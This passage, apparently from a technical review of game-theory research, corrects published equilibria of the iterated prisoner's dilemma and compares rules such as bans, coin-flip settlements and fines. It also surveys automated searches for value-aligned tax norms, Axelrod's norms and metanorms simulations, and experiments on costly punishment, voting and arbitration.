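| Equality | Gain | Tit for tat or "mostly cooperate"; Bob always cooperates | Tit for tat, and "mostly defect" with Bob always defecting |

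Most of the corrections follow from the exact averages over ten rounds when Bob always makes the same move:

| Alice's strategy | Bob's move | Alice's points per round | Bob's points per round | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Defect | 2.85 | 3.3 | 0.65 |
| "Mostly cooperate" | Defect | 1.5 | 6 | 0 |
| "Mostly defect" | Defect | 2.85 | 3.3 | 0.65 |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate | 6.15 | 5.7 | 0.74 |
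| "Mostly cooperate" | Cooperate | 6.15 | 5.7 | 0.74 |
| "Mostly defect" | Cooperate | 7.5 | 3 | 0 |

Montes and Sierra report that tit for tat by Alice against constant defection by Bob is stable whenever Alice seeks gain. But Bob earns 3.3 points a round by defecting and would earn 5.7 by cooperating, since Alice would reciprocate. He would also switch if he cared about equality, because the equality score would rise from 0.65 to 0.74. Tit for tat and "mostly defect" do lead to the same moves once Bob always defects, as Montes and Sierra reasoned, but whether Bob wants to keep defecting depends on what Alice would do if he stopped.

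"Mostly cooperate" fails for a similar reason when Alice wants equality and Bob wants gain. Bob can exploit Alice because she keeps cooperating after he defects. He does best by cooperating about 29% of the time, which is enough to make her cooperate permanently if she opened with a defection. This earns him about 7.1 points a round, compared with 5.7 for constant cooperation. Montes and Sierra mention this peak at low rates of cooperation when they describe their results, but they don't account for it in their list of equilibria.

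They also describe cooperation as the only equilibrium when both players want equality, but it is also stable for Alice to play "mostly defect" while Bob always defects. Switching to tit for tat would leave Alice's score unchanged, and switching to "mostly cooperate" would lower it to 0. Bob would lower his score to about 0.59 by cooperating 10% of the time and to 0 by always cooperating. Both players would prefer the cooperative equilibrium, which scores 0.74, but neither can reach it by changing only their own strategy.

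The same pair of strategies is stable when Bob wants gain. He earns 3.3 points a round by always defecting and 3 by always cooperating, and any mix of the two earns him less than constant defection. At around 70% cooperation he earns 1.9, because he has usually triggered Alice's permanent defection but keeps cooperating with her. "Mostly defect" against constant defection is therefore an equilibrium for all four pairings of values.

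The cooperative equilibrium for equality comes from how the score is calculated rather than from a shared wish to cooperate. If Alice plays tit for tat, her moves are an opening coin flip followed by Bob's earlier moves, so their records differ only in her first move and his latest one. However often Bob cooperates, their totals are equal half the time and 9 points apart the other half. Cooperation raises the score only because it makes both totals larger, so that a 9-point gap is a smaller share of them. If the score measured the gap in points, Bob would have no reason to prefer cooperating with a tit-for-tat player to defecting against one.

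### Which conclusions hold

Montes and Sierra concluded that Alice's value decides the outcome, because she is the player who can respond. This holds if she seeks gain. The only equilibrium is then permanent defection by Bob, whatever he values, although both players would do better by their own standards if she used tit for tat and he cooperated. If she seeks equality, there is a cooperative equilibrium even with a gain-seeking partner, and it is Pareto optimal, but cooperation is not guaranteed because the defecting equilibrium also exists.

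An equality-seeker can therefore influence a selfish partner, as well as be influenced by one, if the partner's choice affects what the equality-seeker does next. Bob gains nothing by cooperating when both players' probabilities are fixed in advance, but he gains 2.4 points a round when Alice uses tit for tat. Fehr and Schmidt likewise found conditions under which a few people who dislike inequality give a selfish majority a reason to contribute. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) found in simulations that some types of moral agent could steer selfish ones towards cooperation.

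The exact equilibria depend heavily on a minor detail, the coin flip that decides Alice's first move. If she always opened by cooperating, Bob would earn 6 points a round against "mostly defect" by always cooperating and 3.6 by always defecting. Constant defection would no longer be an equilibrium for any pairing of values, and tit for tat with constant cooperation would be an equilibrium for every pairing. Cooperating is not worthwhile with the coin flip because it spoils half of Bob's games against "mostly defect" before he has done anything.

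That result would also be fragile, because it depends on Alice having no option to always defect. Montes and Sierra gave that option to random players but not to the player with a memory. If Alice had it, a gain-seeking Alice would always defect against a constant cooperator and earn 9 points a round. Mutual defection would again be stable for every pairing, and cooperation would be stable only when Alice seeks equality. The broad pattern in the corrected results therefore holds after a change of opening if Alice also has the option to always defect.

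### Strategies outside the experiment

Bob's options were even narrower than Alice's. He could not respond to anything she did or take account of how many rounds remained. If Alice played tit-for-tat, a gain-seeking Bob who could plan ahead would cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when she could no longer respond. If she opened by cooperating, this would earn him 63 points instead of 60.

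With both players free to plan, it is no longer obvious that a gain-seeker pulls an equality-seeker into defection. Consider a game of only two rounds in which Alice wants equality and Bob wants points. Bob defects in the second round, since nothing follows it. Alice usually defects too, to avoid falling behind. But if she is already 9 points ahead, she prefers to cooperate, because that lets Bob catch up. Working back to the first round gives these results for the whole game:

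| First round | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | Bob gets 9; equality 1 | Bob gets 12; equality −0.6 |
| **Alice defects** | Bob gets 9; equality 0 | Bob gets 6; equality 1 |

Alice wants to match Bob's first move, and Bob wants to do the opposite of hers. If she defects, he would rather cooperate and let her compensate him in the second round. No pair of definite first moves is stable, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium both players randomise. Alice cooperates in the first round with probability 1/2 and Bob with probability 8/13.

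Permanent defection by both players still meets Montes and Sierra's definition, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But it requires Alice to keep defecting even if she pulls ahead, when cooperating would restore the equality she cares about. The definition does not require that players would want to follow their strategies in situations that never arise in play. Adding that requirement makes little difference to the prediction for a selfish player in a game of known length, because permanent defection meets it too. It can change the prediction for a player who values equality, because that player has a reason to let a partner who has fallen behind catch up.

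## One value scored under different rules

An alignment equilibrium describes which strategies are stable under fixed rules. To judge a rule by its effect on a value, we have to solve the game again under each rule and score the result. The iterated prisoner's dilemma is small enough that we can do this by hand. The figures for the game in this section are our own calculations, not published results.

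### Three versions of a three-round game

Alice and Bob play three rounds with the usual payoffs, know how long the game lasts and care only about their expected points. We compare the default rules with the two regulations from the ASL example. The first bans defecting after two defections in a row, and the second settles mutual defection with a coin flip that gives one player 9 points and the other 0.

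Under the default rules and the ban, a player's total depends only on how often each player cooperates:

total = 9 − 3 × (own cooperations) + 6 × (partner's cooperations).

Under the default rules, both players defect in every round, as before, and each finishes with 9.

Under the ban, a player who has already defected twice must cooperate in the last round. Anyone else still defects. Each player must therefore cooperate at least once, and has no reason to do so more than once because neither can affect how often the other cooperates. Cooperating once lowers a player's own score by 3 and raises the other's by 6, so each finishes with 9 − 3 + 6 = 12.

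Backward induction does not determine the round in which each player cooperates. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 3 points in any round, so a player is indifferent between the three rounds, and all nine combinations of timing can occur in equilibrium.

With the coin flip, mutual defection earns each player 4.5 on average. Defection still dominates, since it earns 9 instead of 6 against a cooperator and an average of 4.5 instead of 0 against a defector. The expected total is 13.5, with a 1/8 chance each of 0 and 27 and a 3/8 chance each of 9 and 18. A risk-averse player would still defect, because the worst outcome of the flip is 0, which is what a cooperator always gets against a defector.

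### Scoring the results

We can rate these outcomes with the gain and equality scores that Montes and Sierra used for alignment equilibria, both averaged over the rounds.

| Rules | Expected points each | Gain | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Ban | 12 | −1/9 | −0.07 to 1 |
| Coin flip | 13.5 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Constant cooperation, for comparison | 18 | 1/3 | 1 |

The ban gets a range because its equality score depends on the timing:

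| Rounds in which they cooperate | Totals after each round | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the same round | Always equal | 1 |
| One in round 2, the other in round 3 | 3–3, 3–12, 12–12 | 0.60 |
| One in round 1, the other in round 2 | 0–9, 9–9, 12–12 | 0.33 |
| One in round 1, the other in round 3 | 0–9, 3–12, 12–12 | −0.07 |

If each player picked a round at random, the average score would be 0.53. If both were even slightly impatient, they would put off the loss until round three, and the score would be 1. A single score for the ban would therefore depend on an unstated assumption about how the players choose between options they value equally.

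With the coin flip, one player has all the points after the first round, which scores −1. After the second round, the players are level half the time and one has all the points the other half, so the average score is 0. After the third, one player has all 27 points a quarter of the time and the split is 18–9 otherwise, so the average is again 0. The average over the whole game is −1/3.

### Why the coin flip raises gain and lowers equality

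In a round, mutual defection normally gives the pair 6 points, defection by only one player gives them 9, and mutual cooperation gives them 12. The coin flip raises the pair's total from 6 to 9 by giving all 9 points to one player, so the extra points always come with a gap between the players' scores. The ban raises the total through one act of cooperation by each player, and the effects of these two acts on the gap cancel out by the end.

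Gain and equality conflict here only because the comparison is limited to the default rules, the ban and the coin flip. Constant cooperation beats all three outcomes on gain and matches the best of them on equality. A guaranteed fine of more than 3 points for each defection would produce constant cooperation, so no one would ever be fined, and the community could become richer without giving up equality.

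### Players who want equality

The results change if Alice and Bob both care only about the equality score, which gives them the same goal.

Under the default rules, the players get the maximum equality score of 1 if they both make the same move in every round. Eight sequences of moves do this, ranging from constant defection, which earns each player 9 points, to constant cooperation, which earns each player 18. Of these eight, the ban rules out only constant defection. The players can still score 1, but the least each can earn while doing so rises from 9 points to 12.

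The coin flip has a much larger effect. Mutual defection now creates a gap between the players, so they can stay equal after every round only by always cooperating. Of the three rules, the coin flip produces the least equality among payoff-seekers, but it is the only one that gives equality-seekers a reason to cooperate throughout. It also gives them a single target, whereas under the other rules they would have to guess which of several matching sequences their partner intended.

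This incentive disappears if Bob is certain to defect in the first round, because the round will end 9–0 or 0–9 whatever Alice does. Cooperating then neither helps nor hurts her. If there is any chance that Bob will cooperate, cooperating is better. An equality-seeker who plays a single round against a payoff-seeker is worse off, because the payoff-seeker defects and the score is −1 whichever move the equality-seeker makes.

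### What the ranking depends on

We assumed a definition of equality, a length for the game and a way of choosing moves. Changing any of them can change which rule looks best.

Here are five ways to measure equality for the same payoff-seeking players in the same three-round games:

| Measure | Default | Ban | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality score, averaged over all rounds | 1 | −0.07 to 1 | −0.33 |
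| Equality score after the last round only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reduction in relative inequality per round | 0 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Equality score of the expected totals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected points of whoever finishes poorer | 9 | 12 | 6.75 |

The third measure is the equality score that Sierra and colleagues applied to taxes. Both this score and the last-round score ignore the order in which the players cooperate, so the ban ties with the default rules. The fourth treats equality as equal chances, which makes a fair coin as equal as anything else. The fifth measures how well the poorer player does, and it ranks the ban first. All five are reasonable meanings of equality. Depending on the measure and the timing, the default rules come first alone, two or all three rules tie for first, or the ban comes first alone.

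The number of rounds matters as well. Each cell gives the gain score and then the equality score, averaged over all rounds:

| Rounds | Default | Ban | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33; 1 | −0.33; 1 | 0; −1 |
| 3 | −0.33; 1 | −0.11; −0.07 to 1 | 0; −0.33 |
| 10 | −0.33; 1 | −0.13; 0.81 to 1 | 0; 0.17 |

The ban has no effect until the third round. In a ten-round game it forces each player to cooperate three times, a slightly lower rate than in a three-round game, so the gain score falls a little. The coin flip's equality score rises with the length of the game, and would reach about 0.70 after 100 rounds, because wins and losses tend to even out as a share of the total. But the expected gap in points between the players also grows, from 13.5 after three rounds to about 72 after 100, so by that measure the longer game is less equal.

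The assumption about how players choose has the largest effect. This table covers three rounds and again lists gain first and equality second. The random players choose with equal probability among the moves the rules allow, and the equality-seekers coordinate on a perfect score.

| Players | Default | Ban | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek points | −0.33; 1 | −0.11; −0.07 to 1 | 0; −0.33 |
| Choose at random | 0; 0.20 | 0.03; 0.26 | 0.08; −0.05 |
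| Seek equality | −0.33 to 0.33; 1 | −0.11 to 0.33; 1 | 0.33; 1 |

Among random players, the ban improves both scores. Among payoff-seekers, it cannot improve equality, which is already perfect, and may greatly reduce it. A designer who tested the ban on random players would expect it to make the community more equal, but could be wrong if the players were payoff-seekers.

### Searching for rules automatically

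Two regulations are easy to compare by hand, but a tax code or a schedule of fines contains many numbers, each of which can be set anywhere within a range. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, proposed choosing these numbers by computer. The designer describes the possible states of the community, writes rules with adjustable numbers, and defines a score for each value. An optimisation algorithm then searches for the numbers that produce the highest score.

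None of the studies of automatic rule design described here used the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The tax comparison and the work on alignment equilibria did, but neither searched for rules. For the automatic search, Montes and Sierra invented a society of 200 agents, ten of whom always try to evade tax. The agents start with between 0 and 100 units of wealth and fall into five equal groups from poorest to richest. At each step, the government collects taxes, fines any evaders it catches, invests the money at 5% and pays it all back out. Twelve numbers define the rules:

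| Rule | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| Tax | A rate for each of the five wealth groups |
| Redistribution | A share of the fund for each group, adding up to 100% |
| Detection | The chance of catching an evader, at most 50% |
| Fine | An extra charge on top of the unpaid tax |

The search uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with 100 random sets of rules and runs 500 ten-step simulations of each to estimate its score. It then picks two sets at random and keeps the better one as a parent, finds a second parent the same way, and blends the two parents' numbers to make new sets. The five best sets survive unchanged into the next generation. The search stops after 500 generations, after 50 without improvement, or once a set scores above 0.9.

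A genetic algorithm suits the task because it works without information on how the score changes when a number changes slightly. Suppose the only adjustable number in the prisoner's dilemma is a fine that players always pay when they defect. With a fine below 3, payoff-seekers still defect, so the gain score falls from −1/3 towards −1 as the fine rises. Above 3, they cooperate and the score jumps to 1/3. A search that started with no fine and made only small changes that raised the score would never move, but one that tried fines across the whole range would probably find those above 3 at once.

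### What the search found

The tax society was scored on two values, equality and fairness. Equality was 1 minus twice the Gini index of wealth at the last step. Fairness meant that evaders should end up poor, and its score rose from −1 to 1 with the share of evaders in the poorest fifth. Without rules, equality scored 0.34 and fairness −0.59.

The search found rules that scored 0.95 for equality. They taxed every group at between 20% and 35% and shared out the fund roughly evenly. The best rules for fairness scored 0.93. They took up to 72% from the richer groups, where undetected evaders tended to be, and paid most of the money to the middle groups. Montes and Sierra call both sets optimal, but the search was designed to stop once it passed 0.9, so better rules may exist.

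The rules for fairness still scored 0.60 for equality, because they also narrowed the distribution of wealth. The rules for equality, however, scored −0.28 for fairness, and many of the evaders finished among the richest agents.

In their longer 2022 account of the method, Montes and Sierra tried two ways of pursuing both values at once. One multiplied the scores, with an adjustment so that two bad scores could not make a good one. The other maximised the lower of the two average scores.

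| Objective | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equality only | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness only | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Changing the objective from the product of the two scores to the lower of the two raises equality by 0.03 and lowers fairness by 0.14. That is worthwhile only for someone who cares almost entirely about whichever value is doing worse. An algorithm can find both sets of rules, but the designer makes the moral choice between them by writing the objective.

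Montes and Sierra also measured each rule's contribution using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the improvement a rule brings across every order in which the rules could be switched on. Taxation accounted for 0.50 of the 0.61 improvement in equality. Detection, redistribution and fines each contributed between 0.42 and 0.46 to the improvement in fairness, while taxation contributed only 0.19. A designer could use such figures to drop a rule that adds little.

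In this society, evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, whatever the rules, so a fine can take money from an evader but can't deter one. Montes and Sierra expected the best rules to depend on how the agents reason. The ban's effect in the three-round game depended heavily on this, so the tax rates they found are better read as a demonstration of the method than as advice about taxes.

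### Several values at once

When people disagree about how to combine values, a search can instead return a set of compromises. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* used a similar tax society to test four evolutionary algorithms that look for the Pareto front, the set of all compromises in which no value can be improved without making another worse. With two values, NSGA-II did best on average, though two of the others were statistically tied with it. MOEA/DD did best overall with five values.

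The simulated citizens then voted for one solution on the front. The winner in the two-value test scored 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, which the paper presents as an improvement on Montes and Sierra's results. The comparison is unfair because the winning rules catch 92% of evaders, although the model's stated limit is 50%, and pay the five groups shares of the fund that add up to 276%. Unless the software rescaled these numbers before using them, the rules paid out more money than the government had.

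The vote is also odd. Each citizen picks one of the rules at random and votes for the solution that sets that rule highest for their own wealth group, so a citizen who picks the tax rule votes for a higher tax on their own group.

Another approach is to choose from a list of finished rules. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, warn against choosing by adding up scores. Suppose one rule strongly supports the community's most important value and scores 5, while six minor rules score 1 each. If the community has to choose between the one rule and the six, the six win by 6 to 5. Serramia and colleagues prefer to rank the values and then rank sets of rules by the most important values they support, without using numbers. This prevents many small benefits from outweighing a large one. But a slight preference for one value over another can then determine which rules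 are chosen, however much the second value would lose.

In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model set tax rates for seven income brackets and revised them over 120 simulated months. It gave up some equality when productivity fell sharply and restored it when production stabilised. In the middle of the simulation, it balanced equality and productivity better than the US federal income tax or a standard economic formula for optimal taxes. A rule search could also score rules using values learned from people's comparisons, with the method Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues published in 2026, instead of relying on the designer's own formula.

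### Rules that players would choose to follow

A search for rules can also consider whether agents would obey them. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) let rules compete in a simulated traffic system. Successful rules spread through the population and the others died out, leaving rules that a rational agent would choose to follow. The researchers aimed for coordination and did not score the rules against moral values.

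Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020), in *Norms for Beneficial A.I*, studied a related problem in games with randomly generated payoffs. Agents could hand their decisions to an AI system that saw the true payoffs, while everyone else saw a distorted version. Some policies for the AI systems made the population both richer and more equal, so wealth and equality did not have to conflict there either. But without regulation, purely selfish systems gave their users the greatest advantage, and the better policies would not have spread on their own.

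A search for rules in the iterated prisoner's dilemma could deal with this by solving the game again for every candidate rule. Three rounds require 21 small tables per candidate, so a search as long as Montes and Sierra's, with up to 50,000 candidates, would need about a million tables, which is easy for a computer. Ten rounds would require about 17 billion, unless the program merged situations that differ only in how the players reached them.

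## Norms that players enforce themselves

In the games described so far, fines were automatic and nobody could break a ban. Real communities usually rely on their members to disapprove of defectors, report them or punish them, all of which takes some effort. A norm in the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how much players lose by enforcing it, as well as how much they lose by defecting.

### A cost for breaking the norm

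Crawford and Ostrom represent a norm as a change in payoffs. A player who shares the norm gains something by obeying it, loses something by breaking it, or both. These amounts can be internal, such as pride or guilt, or external, such as praise or a damaged reputation. Only their sum matters for the player's choice. Suppose that Row feels guilt worth 4 points after any defection:

| Row's payoff | Column cooperates | Column defects |
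|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6 | 0 |
| **Row defects** | 9 − 4 = 5 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

Cooperation is now dominant for Row. As with a fine, any total of guilt and pride above 3 is enough, such as guilt of 2 and pride of 1.5.

Crawford and Ostrom compare the internal costs and rewards only with T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. That works for this table because P − S, the gain from defecting against a defector, is also 3, but it can fail for other payoffs. If T = 9, R = 8, P = 3 and S = 0, guilt of 2 exceeds the gain of 1 from exploiting a cooperator but not the gain of 3 from defecting against a defector. The game is then a Stag Hunt, where mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

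A norm of unconditional cooperation also leaves its followers open to exploitation. If Row has internalised it and Column has not, Row cooperates and gets 0, while Column defects and gets 9. Crawford and Ostrom expect such norms to last in small, stable communities but to be fragile when many newcomers arrive who don't share them. A few violations could set off many more unless the community can teach newcomers why the norm matters.

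### Who watches, and why

External costs arise only if someone notices the defection. Two players can work out each other's moves from their own payoffs, but members of a larger group often can't. Crawford and Ostrom therefore keep players from seeing each other's moves and add a monitor, who gives up some payoff to watch and earns a reward for catching a defector. They compare the monitor to a freelance reporter.

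Suppose that a player who defects loses 1 point to guilt and, if the monitor reports it, another 4 to disapproval. Defecting then leaves the player 2 points better off if unobserved and 2 points worse off if caught, so the players are indifferent when the monitor watches half the time. If the monitor loses 1 point by watching and gains 4 by catching someone, it is indifferent when there is a 1/4 chance that at least one player has defected. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player cooperates about 87% of the time. Full cooperation can't last, because a monitor who never catches anyone stops watching.

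In equilibrium, the players' rate of cooperation in this situation depends on the monitor's incentives, although Crawford and Ostrom say it rises as the norm becomes stronger. If disapproval doubles to 8, the monitor needs to watch only a quarter of the time, and the players still cooperate 87% of the time. If the reward for catching someone rises from 4 to 16, they cooperate about 97% of the time. George Tsebelis had made a similar argument about penalties and policing in 1989. A stronger norm does raise cooperation if it adds enough guilt that guilt alone outweighs the gain from defecting.

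Monitoring can also be useless. If guilt and disapproval are worth only 1 each, both players defect even when they are certain to be caught, while the monitor watches every round and collects the reward. A monitor on a fixed salary, by contrast, has little reason to watch, because the pay is the same either way. Crawford and Ostrom note that monitors may do better when they belong to the group and share in the gains from cooperation.

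### What a rule adds

Crawford and Ostrom call a statement a rule only if it includes a sanction, as in "Prisoners must cooperate, or else they lose 2 points," and meets three further conditions. The community must have decided on the sanction collectively. Another norm or rule must permit or require someone to impose it, since taking people's points is normally forbidden. Someone must also have the job of checking whether people comply. Grim trigger threatens defectors, but it is not a rule in this sense because it obliges nobody to carry out the threat.

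Their version of the game with a rule has both a monitor and a sanctioner. Cooperation is a player's best choice on the 9, 6, 3, 0 table if

guilt + (chance of being monitored × disapproval) + (chance of being sanctioned × fine) > 3.

Suppose that guilt and disapproval each lower a defector's payoff by 1 and the fine lowers it by 2. If the monitor and the sanctioner both do their jobs, a defector loses 4 and the players cooperate. A defector loses only 2 without the sanctioner and only 1 without the monitor, so in either case the players defect.

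If everyone cooperates, there are no defectors to catch and no rewards for catching them, so monitors need another reason to keep watching. Crawford and Ostrom list four possible motives for monitors and sanctioners: fear of being punished for neglecting the job, social pressure, moral commitment, and pay that covers the cost. *From Firms to Computation* assumes that someone does this work, since its graduated penalties require someone to keep each player's record and collect the points.

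*The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) objects that the "or else" does not cleanly separate rules from norms, because some consequence can be assumed behind almost any institutional statement except those that describe routine behaviour. People who ignore an unwritten norm, for example, usually expect some reaction. The distinction is still useful in a game because it leads the analyst to ask who imposes the consequence and what they gain by doing so.

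### Axelrod's norms game

Fear of punishment can motivate an enforcer only if someone else is willing to punish negligent enforcers. Axelrod (1986) studied this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, using a game with 20 agents instead of two. Each agent gets one chance to defect per round, and the others might see it. The payoffs are:

| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| An agent defects | +3 for the defector, −1 for each of the other 19 |
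| Someone punishes a defector | −9 for the defector, −2 for the punisher |
| Someone punishes an agent for not punishing (metanorms game only) | −9 for that agent, −2 for the punisher |

If nobody punishes, an agent always scores higher by defecting, although each agent loses 16 points a round when everyone defects and nothing when everyone cooperates. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

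An agent's strategy consists of two numbers, boldness, which determines when it defects, and vengefulness, which is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. Each can take eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. For each opportunity to defect, the computer picks a random chance of being seen, between 0 and 1, and tells the agent. An agent with boldness 3/7 defects if the chance is below 3/7. Each other agent then has that chance of seeing the defection.

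After four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of their strategy, those that scored at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The computer keeps the population at 20. Each strategy is stored as six binary digits, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping when the computer copies it, which gives about one mutation per generation.

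In a population of fully bold agents, one that punishes every defection it sees loses an average of 19 points a round by doing so, while one that never punishes avoids this loss. Vengeful agents therefore tend to die out, and bold ones can then spread. Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations each and got three different outcomes, but correctly concluded that the norm would usually collapse.

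The metanorms game adds punishment for agents that see a defection and don't punish it. Each of the 18 agents not involved is as likely to see this failure as the original defection. An agent's vengefulness also determines how often it punishes non-punishers. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms could prevent defections if the initial conditions were favourable enough.

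### Running the model for longer

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both of Axelrod's models and ran each one 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which would have taken far more computing power than he had. In the norms game, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had said. In the metanorms game, the norm was established in nearly every run after 100 generations but had collapsed in most of them by the end. Initial conditions did not matter in the long run, because mutation can eventually take the population from any state to any other.

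A successful norm can undermine itself. A defector gains 3 points while everyone else loses 1, so it moves 4 points ahead. If all 19 others punish every defection they see, the defector expects to lose 171 points times the chance that any given player sees it, while each punisher expects to lose 2 points times that chance. Defecting is an advantage only if the chance is below 4/169, or about 2.4%, so each player has little chance of seeing the few defections that remain.

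When a defection is very hard to see, an agent that ignores it is also very unlikely to be seen. An agent loses 2 points by punishing the defection, and by ignoring it loses an average of 162 points times the chance of being seen, even if everyone is fully vengeful. The agent therefore loses less by ignoring the defection if that chance is below 1/81, or about 1.2%, so metanorms put little pressure on agents to punish the defections that are hardest to see.

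In the simulation, defections often stop altogether for a while. Every agent then gets the same payoff however vengeful it is, and vengefulness drifts at random. If it has drifted low enough by the time a bold mutant appears, boldness spreads and the norm collapses. Frequent mutation prevents some of these collapses because it produces regular defections, which give vengeful agents an advantage before vengefulness has drifted far. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the mutation rate to a tenth of Axelrod's, the norm collapsed much sooner.

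They found several other changes that reversed or strengthened Axelrod's result:

| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost and severity of punishing non-punishers divided by 10 | The norm collapses quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm is established in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | The norm collapses quickly and almost always stays collapsed |

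The first change seems reasonable, since people rarely get as angry with someone who fails to complain about a latecomer as with the latecomer. The second is surprising but follows from the same arithmetic. A larger temptation makes defecting worthwhile up to a 6.5% chance of being seen, so defections are easier to see and agents that ignore them are more likely to be caught. The third changes only the procedure for selecting successful agents, which Axelrod's theory does not specify.

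Galan and Izquierdo showed that five short runs with one set of payoffs could not establish that metanorms work, but they did not show that metanorms fail in general. The payoffs were also extreme, because in a single round an agent could gain at most 3 points by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others.

Later work has tried to make the model more realistic. One version replaces evolution with individual learning, because agents in an online market can't copy strategies they can't see. It also lets agents punish a non-punisher only if they saw the original defection. Another version gives each agent separate probabilities of punishing defectors and non-punishers. Axelrod had speculated that these probabilities needed to be linked, but norms emerged more efficiently when they were separate. Galan and Izquierdo, however, had expected the norm to fail in the long run without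 a strong link, because agents that obeyed it but left enforcement to others would have an advantage. A test of separate probabilities should therefore run for many generations.

### Costly punishment between two people

Experiments can show whether people choose to pay to punish others. Dreber and colleagues (2008), in *Winners Don't Punish*, gave players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma a third move, which cost them 1 unit and took 4 from their partner. The option increased cooperation but not average payoffs, and the people who earned most tended not to use it. This correlation doesn't prove that punishing lowered people's earnings, because someone with an uncooperative partner would probably earn less and punish more.

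*When Punishment Pays* argues that the result comes from the design. Players could punish only instead of cooperating, whereas in most punishment experiments they first choose whether to cooperate and then whether to punish. The game was also played only in pairs, where a player can already retaliate by defecting. On the 9, 6, 3, 0 table, withdrawing cooperation takes 6 points from the partner and earns the player 3 more in that round. Punishing takes only 4 points from the partner and loses the player 1.

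The paper goes too far in treating cooperation between two people as a solved problem. If tit for tat had already produced full cooperation, the new option could not have increased it. But the argument explains why the finding may not apply to larger groups. A member who stops contributing to a shared project harms everyone, while a fine can target only the person who defected.

Punishment might also have worked poorly because the players had equal power and could easily retaliate. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong players with weak ones, whose punishments did less damage. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Even with unequal power, adding punishment brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made the punished player more likely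 both to defect and to retaliate.

### Punishment and reciprocity in groups

*Cultural evolution in the laboratory* tracked punishment in a contribution game over successive "generations" of participants, with later generations receiving advice. When punishing was free, many people did it from the first generation that received advice onwards. When it cost 1 cent, the number of punishers in one series fell to zero by the fourth generation but later recovered, averaging five per generation over the last seven. The free version is weaker evidence about whether punishment causes cooperation, because contributions were high throughout.

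Groups can also try to reciprocate without a separate punishment. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2016) argue in *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* that this often fails because people who would cooperate with cooperators can't coordinate their response to a free rider. If only some withdraw their contributions, those who keep contributing fall behind and lose the motivation to continue. The researchers made the reciprocal strategy part of the institution, so members no longer had to coordinate it themselves. In their experiment, this could protect groups of reciprocators from that failure.

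### Choosing the rule by vote

A fine may work differently if the players chose it. This is hard to test by comparing groups that adopted a fine with groups that did not, because the groups that adopted one may contain more people who wanted to cooperate anyway. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) avoided this problem. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma and then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. A computer randomly selected whether the vote would count. If the vote did not count, the computer randomly selected whether to introduce the fine.

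The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but whose fine was chosen by the group in some cases and by the computer in others. The fine increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it. Neither the fine itself nor the kind of people who supported it explains this difference, so something about the democratic choice also affected behaviour.

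The type of fine may help to explain this. Fining only players who exploit a cooperator can turn the dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which each player wants to do what they expect the other to do. A vote for the fine could then reassure players that others intend to cooperate. If this is the main reason the vote matters, it should matter less when every defection is fined, since that fine makes cooperation the better move whatever the other player does.

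### Arbitration when players disagree about the past

Punishment can do harm when the supposed offence was an accident. Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew proposed arbitration as a remedy in 2021, and *IPDToolkit* (Ross, Fikes and colleagues, 2024) presents software that simulates it and identifies the strategies people use. Players take turns, and sometimes the computer makes an intended cooperation look like a defection, so they disagree about what happened. A player who sees an apparent defection can ask an arbitrator whether it was an error, and both players learn the ruling.

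An error harms two tit-for-tat players more when they move alternately than when they move simultaneously. In the simultaneous game, it makes them take turns defecting, but when they alternate, each copies the move just before, so both defect for good. On the 9, 6, 3, 0 table, their average would fall from 6 to 3, compared with 4.5 in the simultaneous game.

The simplest remedy is a version of tit for tat that calls the arbitrator after every apparent defection and forgives those ruled to be errors. It depends on the arbitrator's accuracy, because if the arbitrator misses an error, the player retaliates and the later defections are real. Cooperation could then resume if the arbitrator mistakenly excused one of them.

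Boyd and Mathew's strategy, arbitration tit for tat, also tracks each player's standing. If the arbitrator finds an error, the accused stays in good standing and cooperation continues. If the arbitrator finds a real defection, even wrongly, the accused accepts bad standing and cooperates to restore good standing. The other player's retaliation does not count as a new offence. Ross and colleagues show that two players using this strategy can return to cooperation within a round whichever way the arbitrator rules.

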